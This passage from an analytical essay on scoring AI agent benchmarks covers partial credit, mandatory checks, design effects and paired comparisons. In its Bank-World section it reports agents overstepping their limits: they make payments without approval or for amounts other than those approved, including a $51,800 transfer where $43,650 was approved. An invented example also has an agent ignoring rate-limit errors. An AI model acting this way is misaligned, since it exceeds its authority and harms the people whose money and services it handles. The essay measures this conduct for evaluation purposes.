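Opus met every criterion on 44.5% of the tasks and averaged only about 44% of the criteria on the rest, which gives an overall average of 68.9%. If each criterion had an independent 68.9% chance of success, Opus would have met all six on only about 11% of tasks, so its mistakes were concentrated in certain runs. The average alone suggests that Opus typically got about two thirds of the way through a task, and the pass rate doesn't show the pattern either. A count of runs in each score range would show it.

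The study also suggests that separate criteria help even when a builder wants only a pass or a fail. Jang and colleagues had people check 120 of Opus's runs, criterion by criterion. A model judge that gave a single verdict on each run agreed with the human labels 75.2% of the time. When the judge checked the criteria separately and a run passed only if it met all of them, agreement rose to 92.6%. The human raters used the same criteria as the judge, which probably favoured the second method, but the difference is large.

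### Rules that combine the two

Three benchmarks use a mixed rule. SkillCraft's is the threshold, which tolerates a few errors but ignores which errors they are.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) sets the score to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement and otherwise gives partial credit. The benchmark has 50 tasks in two simulated banks, and Rupawalla ran each of four models eight times on every task, for 1,600 attempts.

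Approval is one type of mandatory requirement. In multi-turn tasks, where a simulated employee answers questions and revises instructions, the agent has to get certain payments approved before making them. In nine such tasks that Rupawalla audited, 41 attempts made a payment without approval or for an amount other than the one approved, and all 41 scored zero. In one attempt, Gemini 4 Argon transferred $51,800 when the approved amount was $43,650. Partial credit would have rewarded the agent for its calculations and paperwork.

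Mandatory checks must also test what the task requires. In another task, the agent distributes $40,000 among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the payments added up to $40,000, but one partner received $165 too much and the other two received too little. A check on the total would have accepted all 15, but the grader rejected them because it checks each partner's payment.

Only 130 of the 1,600 attempts earned partial credit, while 812 scored zero and 658 earned full marks. Those 130 still changed the order of some models. On single-turn tasks, where the agent gets no further instructions from the user, Gemini's average score was 0.513 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 0.438, although Opus had more full passes, 84 to Gemini's 77 out of 200 attempts each. Gemini's average was higher because 28 of its attempts earned partial credit, compared with four for Opus, and these attempts scored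 about 0.9 on average. The same reversal occurred between Gemini and GPT-6.1 Sol on the multi-turn tasks. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

A zero also doesn't show why an agent failed. All 32 attempts at one task scored zero, and those scores alone show only that the task is hard or broken. The per-criterion results show that all 32 failed the same check, on how much the bank could still pay a customer's suppliers. In the run that Rupawalla traced, the agent had read how much the customer had already borrowed but left it out of the calculation.

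APIFlow-Bench has the simplest rule of the three, because only the final state and answer determine whether a run passes. Wan and colleagues record checkpoints, such as whether the agent slowed down after exceeding a rate limit, only for diagnosis. The pass rate therefore needs no weights, but an agent can repeatedly behave badly without lowering it.

### Two agents under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Two agents each attempt ten hard cocktail tasks with 25 values per file. They send their own requests to the rate-limited service.

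- Agent A gets every value right in all ten runs. In four of them, it ignores a 429 error and keeps sending requests.
- Agent B always slows down when it receives a 429 error. Four of its files are perfect, and the other six contain three wrong values each, which gives them 94 points under SkillCraft's weights.

The table applies each rule to the same 20 runs. For the Bank-World rule, the builder makes respecting the rate limit mandatory. For the APIFlow-Bench rule, the builder only records whether a run respects the limit and requires every value to be correct.

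| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillCraft: at least 90 points | 10 of 10 pass | 10 of 10 pass | Tie |
| Bank-World: a failed mandatory check scores zero | 0.60 on average | 0.96 on average | B leads |
| APIFlow-Bench: the final result decides | 10 of 10 pass | 4 of 10 pass | A leads |

All three results are reasonable. Agent A is better for someone who copies the values straight into a database. Agent B is safer for someone whose access depends on good behaviour, as it does with PokéAPI. Someone who only needs a rough draft of the menu has little reason to prefer either. The rule should therefore depend on how people will use the output, and a builder can usually decide that before running any agent.

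### Can the user repair the errors?

Partial credit is a good measure of a file's value if the user can easily find and fix its mistakes, which depends on how visible they are as well as how many there are. If an agent leaves four of 25 values blank, the user knows which four to look up. If it fills in four wrong values, the user has to check all 25, which means doing most of the task again. SkillCraft's typical weights give the file with wrong values a higher score, though the user would probably prefer the one with blanks.

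Some errors cannot be undone. An agent that emails the wrong person or makes an unapproved payment has caused harm that its other correct steps don't offset. A mandatory check that sets the score to zero on failure is better for these errors than a heavily weighted check, because an agent can make up for lost points on other steps.

Tasks on read-only APIs produce only a file. Their errors can usually be fixed, so partial credit suits them better than it suits Bank-World's payments. The main exception is a file that another program uses without anyone reading it first. Invalid JSON or a missing record can make such a file worthless, which is a good reason for mandatory checks.

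### Are the subtasks independent?

One of the Odysseys tasks asks the agent to find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts, check whether a certain cooking pot is available in light green, and find a video on installing a part for a dishwasher. These errands are unrelated, so an agent that completes two of them has done two thirds of the useful work. Entries for five cocktails are similarly independent.

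When each step depends on the one before, the average score across steps depends on where an agent makes its first mistake. Suppose a task involves five cocktails, each dependent on the previous one, and two agents each make one mistake. The agent that goes wrong at the second cocktail gets only the first right and scores 20%, while the agent that goes wrong at the fifth scores 80%. A pass rate counts both runs as failures. A builder who wants more detail can report how many steps each agent completed before its first error, which at least describes correctly what the number measures.

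Many tasks have both independent and dependent parts. In the cat-breed encyclopedia, the entries are independent, but the summary statistics use all of them, so one wrong entry can make a total wrong. A builder can give partial credit for the entries and report separately whether the summary is correct. The grader can also recompute the summary from the agent's own entries, which shows whether the agent made a second mistake or only carried the first one forward.

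### What are the results for?

Results for each criterion are more useful for diagnosis than any single number. Rupawalla's single-turn tasks have separate criteria for the main decision and for the actions that follow from it. The four models reached an accepted decision in 574 of 800 attempts but left required actions incomplete in 173 of those 574. Neither the average score nor the pass rate would have revealed this problem. Knowing about it, a developer can work on finishing tasks instead of on financial reasoning.

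The builder should choose the main measure for ranking before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could pick the one that puts a favoured model first, as the ClawForge table shows. Partial credit is the better choice if most agents pass almost nothing, as the UI-TARS models did. If most agents meet most criteria, a strict pass rate may spread them out more. On the research-intern tasks, the best and worst of ten models were 24 points apart on tasks completed but 15 points apart on tests passed. A wider spread is useful only if the scores don't also vary more from run to run.

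The strict pass rate is the natural starting point for deciding whether to deploy an agent, provided that the required checks match what the user needs. When an agent works unattended, nobody is there to finish its partial results. It also has to succeed consistently, which a pass rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show. On Bank-World's 25 multi-turn tasks, Grok 4.7 fully passed 22 at least once in eight attempts but none of them every time. GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed only 14 at least once, but passed five of them in all eight attempts. Someone who wants to automate one of those five tasks would have good reason to choose Sol.

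A pass rate counts an unfinished report and an unapproved payment as the same failure. In the nine audited tasks, Sol broke the approval rule in 13 of the 63 attempts in which it made payments, while Grok never broke it in 67. A bank might reasonably prefer an agent that fails more often but doesn't move money without permission, so anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs a list of the serious errors and how often each occurred.

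Some developers also use benchmark scores as rewards in training. Jang and colleagues point out that partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from, whereas pass-or-fail scoring gives no reward to a model that never passes. But Rupawalla warns that training amplifies any mistake in the grading. For example, rewarding an unauthorized payment could teach a model to make more of them. For training, partial credit with mandatory checks is a sensible compromise, although neither study tested it.

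Benchmark builders can publish the result of each criterion with little extra work, since the grader already computes it. Other researchers can then apply their own thresholds, weights and mandatory checks, which they can't do if the benchmark releases only a pass rate. A SkillCraft-style benchmark could report the share of files that score at least 90, the share that are completely correct, the average score, and the number of files that earn no credit for correct data. If one agent leads on all of these, the choice among them doesn't affect which agent ranks first. If the lead changes, readers can see which kind of performance each agent is better at.

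## How small a difference between agents can such a benchmark detect?

A benchmark score is an estimate, because similar tasks, or a second run of the same tasks, would have produced a slightly different score. In SkillCraft, GPT-5.2 solved 109 of 126 tasks in the base mode and 114 in Skill Mode. Whether those five extra tasks reflect a real improvement depends on how much the score varies by chance, and it varies much more with 126 tasks in 21 families than it would with 126 unrelated tasks.

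### Why 126 tasks count as about 36

The six variants of a family share their tools, API and grader, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together, and the sixth result adds little information to the first five.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this overlap. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between families instead of within them. At 0, variants behave like unrelated tasks, and at 1, all six always give the same result. The design effect, which Kish proposed for surveys in 1965, turns ρ into a correction. For families of m tasks,

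design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is multiplied by the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would provide the same information.

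If we assume ρ is 0.5, SkillCraft's design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, so its 126 tasks are equivalent to 126 / 3.5 = 36 independent tasks. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard error rises from √(0.9 × 0.1 / 126), or 2.7 points, to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 36), or 5 points. The 95% interval, about two standard errors each way, widens from roughly 85–95% to 80–100%.

Chen and colleagues don't publish results by family, so readers can't calculate the real ρ from their paper. Values from other benchmarks vary widely. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that, for real results on MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one. That implies a ρ of about 0.28. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, reports a ρ of about 0.9 among questions written from the same rule. Its more than 5,000 questions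 carried as much information as about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three leading models.

| Assumed ρ | Effective tasks in SkillCraft | Standard error at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 2.7 points |
| 0.28 | 53 | 4.1 points |
| 0.5 | 36 | 5.0 points |
| 0.9 | 23 | 6.3 points |

This correction treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. Someone who only wants to know which agent does better on these exact 126 tasks can ignore it and account only for variation between runs. But a claim that saved scripts help agents in general also covers other task families, so it needs the correction.

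### Comparing two modes on the same tasks

Both SkillCraft modes use the same tasks, and a task that is hard in one mode is usually hard in the other. A paired comparison removes this shared difficulty by using only the tasks where the two results differ.

GPT-5.2's net gain of five tasks could mean five gained and none lost, or 17 gained and 12 lost. If the mode made no difference, each task whose result changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Five changes would then all go the same way 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. With ten gained and five lost, chance would produce a gap at least that large 30% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.1 had net gains of two tasks each, and even if they lost none, chance would produce a gap that large half the time. For GLM-4.7's net gain of 17, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time,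 even with the least favourable split that fits its totals.

The coin test still treats every task as independent. To allow for families as well, a builder can compare the modes family by family:

1. For each family, subtract the number of tasks solved in the base mode from the number solved in Skill Mode.
2. Add up the 21 differences to get the total gain, and calculate their standard deviation.
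3. Multiply the standard deviation by √21 to get the standard error of the total gain, in tasks.
4. Multiply that by 2.09, the value for 21 families, to get the margin of a 95% interval.

The table applies this to two invented ways in which GPT-5.2 could have gained its five tasks, or 4.0 percentage points.

| Comparison | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, ignoring families | 4.0 points | −3.9 to +11.8 |
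| Paired: seven families gain one task, two lose one | 2.3 points | −0.8 to +8.7 |
| Paired: one family gains four tasks, one gains three, one loses two | 4.3 points | −5.0 to +12.9 |

All three intervals include zero. Pairing helps a lot when the changes are spread across families, but gives no advantage when a few families account for most of them.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that an experiment would detect 80% of the time. With 21 families, this is about 2.95 standard errors. With the same numbers, that comes to 6.7 points (about eight tasks) for the evenly spread gains and 12.6 points (about 16 tasks) for the concentrated ones.

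All eight models gained tasks in Skill Mode, which is better evidence than a gain by any one of them. If each model were an independent coin toss, this would happen by chance once in 256 attempts. But the models attempted the same tasks, so a single cause, such as a token limit that stops long base runs, could have produced all eight gains.

### APIFlow-Bench's intervals

Wan and colleagues report intervals that allow for clustering, calculated with a method called a cluster bootstrap. Each model attempted the 11 longest chains five times, for 55 runs. The researchers drew 11 chains at random, with repeats allowed, kept all five runs of each chain together, and calculated the pass rate. They did this 2,000 times and used the range containing the middle 90% of the pass rates as the interval.

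Treating the 55 runs as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. Doubling an interval's width corresponds to a design effect of about 4, so the 55 runs carried as much information as about 14 independent ones. The pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office assistants, also found that runs of the same task are correlated (ρ = 0.48), and the paper resamples whole tasks for the same reason.

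GPT-5.5 led with 72.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed with 69.1%, a difference of two runs out of 55. The intervals of all 19 models overlapped, including that of the weakest model, which scored 44%. Wan and colleagues conclude that they cannot say any model beats another.

That is right for the leaders but probably too cautious for the two ends of the ranking. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, especially when the same chains are hard for both models. Resampling the chains and calculating the difference between the two models each time would give a tighter, paired comparison. But nineteen models make 171 pairs, so at the 5% level about nine pairs would look different even if all the models were equal. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for the number of pairs and also handles clustered data.

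### Running each task more than once

To make their results repeatable, Chen and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and temperature ten times each on 500 software repair tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Even at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then took different approaches.

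Temperature 0 can also change what a benchmark measures. In one agent program, it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it may replace variation between runs with larger differences between questions. Running each task several times at the normal setting is safer.

Repeated runs also show whether an agent succeeds consistently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system for testing agents on business tasks such as changing a hotel booking. The agent questions a simulated user and updates company records, and a run passes only if the final records are exactly right. Li, Ko and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks. The last column below gives the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs.

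| Model | Average pass rate | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only one point. Kimi-K3 is more useful to someone who can check each result and try again, because it failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, compared with Astra's 147. Astra is more useful for unattended work, because it succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks.

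The paper mostly estimates the last column differently, by raising each task's pass rate to the 20th power. This gives GPT-5.4 30.6%, because a task solved 19 times out of 20 counts as just over a third of a solved task. The figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the plain count, so the paper's column appears to mix the two methods.

Running each task 20 times narrowed the intervals surprisingly little. Claude Opus 5's standard error is 1.9 points, and it would have been about 2.1 with one run per task. Opus tends to pass a task every time or never, so repeating a task adds little information about Opus's average. Kimi-K3 is less consistent, and its standard error fell more, from about 2.2 points to 1.6. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the two causes of a high correlation between runs, a consistent agent and tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Builders can measure consistency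 with repeated runs, but they need new tasks to narrow the interval around the average much further.

These intervals account only for chance variation. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an earlier average of 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the paper's leaderboard gives 32.1%. The 5.8-point gap exceeds the paper's 95% margin of 3.5 points, and neither source explains it. The paper counts API errors and other system failures as failed runs, so a difference in how often these occurred is one possible cause.

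### When partial credit narrows the interval

Partial scores vary less than pass/fail scores, so their standard errors are usually smaller. Miller notes that the technical report on the Llama 3 models applied the standard-error formula for pass/fail scores to fractional scores, which made some of its confidence intervals too wide. But a smaller standard error does not make a difference between agents easier to detect if partial scoring shrinks that difference by the same proportion.

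The two invented examples below compare agents A and B on 36 independent tasks. In the first, A passes 80% of tasks and B passes 90%, and every failed file earns 70 points. In the second, each file has 25 values, of which A gets 95% right and B gets 97%, and mistakes are independent. A strict pass requires all 25 to be right.

| Example | Measure | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap / standard error |
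|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed files all earn 70 | Strict pass rate | 10 points | 8.3 points | 1.2 |
| Failed files all earn 70 | Partial credit | 3 points | 2.5 points | 1.2 |
| Independent mistakes | Strict pass rate | 19 points | 11.2 points | 1.7 |
| Independent mistakes | Partial credit | 2 points | 0.9 points | 2.2 |

A gap between two agents usually has to be about two standard errors to count as significant. Partial credit only changes the scale in the first example, but in the second it adds information, because a file with one mistake gets a different score from a file with four. Partial credit also doesn't help when failed runs produce no file, since every score is then 0 or 100.

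### When most tasks are already solved

Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 119 of SkillCraft's 126 tasks (94%) in the base mode, so a better agent could gain at most seven. A successor would have to solve the same 119 tasks and at least six of the other seven to show under the coin test that it was better. Even a perfect agent's gain might not be significant in the comparison by family. It would be if Claude's seven failures were in seven different families, but not if four were in one family and three in another.

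Removing the tasks that every agent solves would make the gaps look larger in percentage terms, but the same seven failures would remain. The builder instead has to add tasks that strong agents sometimes fail. APIFlow-Bench's long chains are such tasks and spread the agents' scores better, but there are only 11 of them, so the intervals are very wide. Halving the intervals would take about 44 chains, which Wan and colleagues could produce by running their generator on more simulated services.

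### More families or more variants?

When variants are strongly correlated, adding new families helps detect small differences far more than adding new variants. The table uses a ρ of 0.5 and a 90% pass rate.

| Design | Tasks | Effective tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 families of 6 | 126 | 36 | 5.0 points |
| 21 families of 12 | 252 | 39 | 4.8 points |
| 42 families of 3 | 126 | 63 | 3.8 points |
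| 42 families of 6 | 252 | 72 | 3.5 points |

Doubling the variants adds three effective tasks, and 21 families can't provide more than 42, however many variants each has. Doubling the families and halving the variants adds 27 effective tasks and leaves the total number of tasks unchanged. However, each new family needs its own wrappers, grader and reference answers, and preferably its own API. SkillCraft's two Dungeons & Dragons families share a service, so an outage or a faulty wrapper could affect all 12 of their tasks.

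Variants are still needed to test whether a script saved on one task works on another, as SkillCraft does, and to compare difficulty tiers. They also add more precision when ρ is low. At ρ = 0.1, doubling the variants would raise the effective number of tasks from 84 to 120, while doubling the families would raise it to 168. A builder can estimate ρ by running a few agents on the first ten or so families, then decide whether to put the remaining effort into new variants or new APIs.
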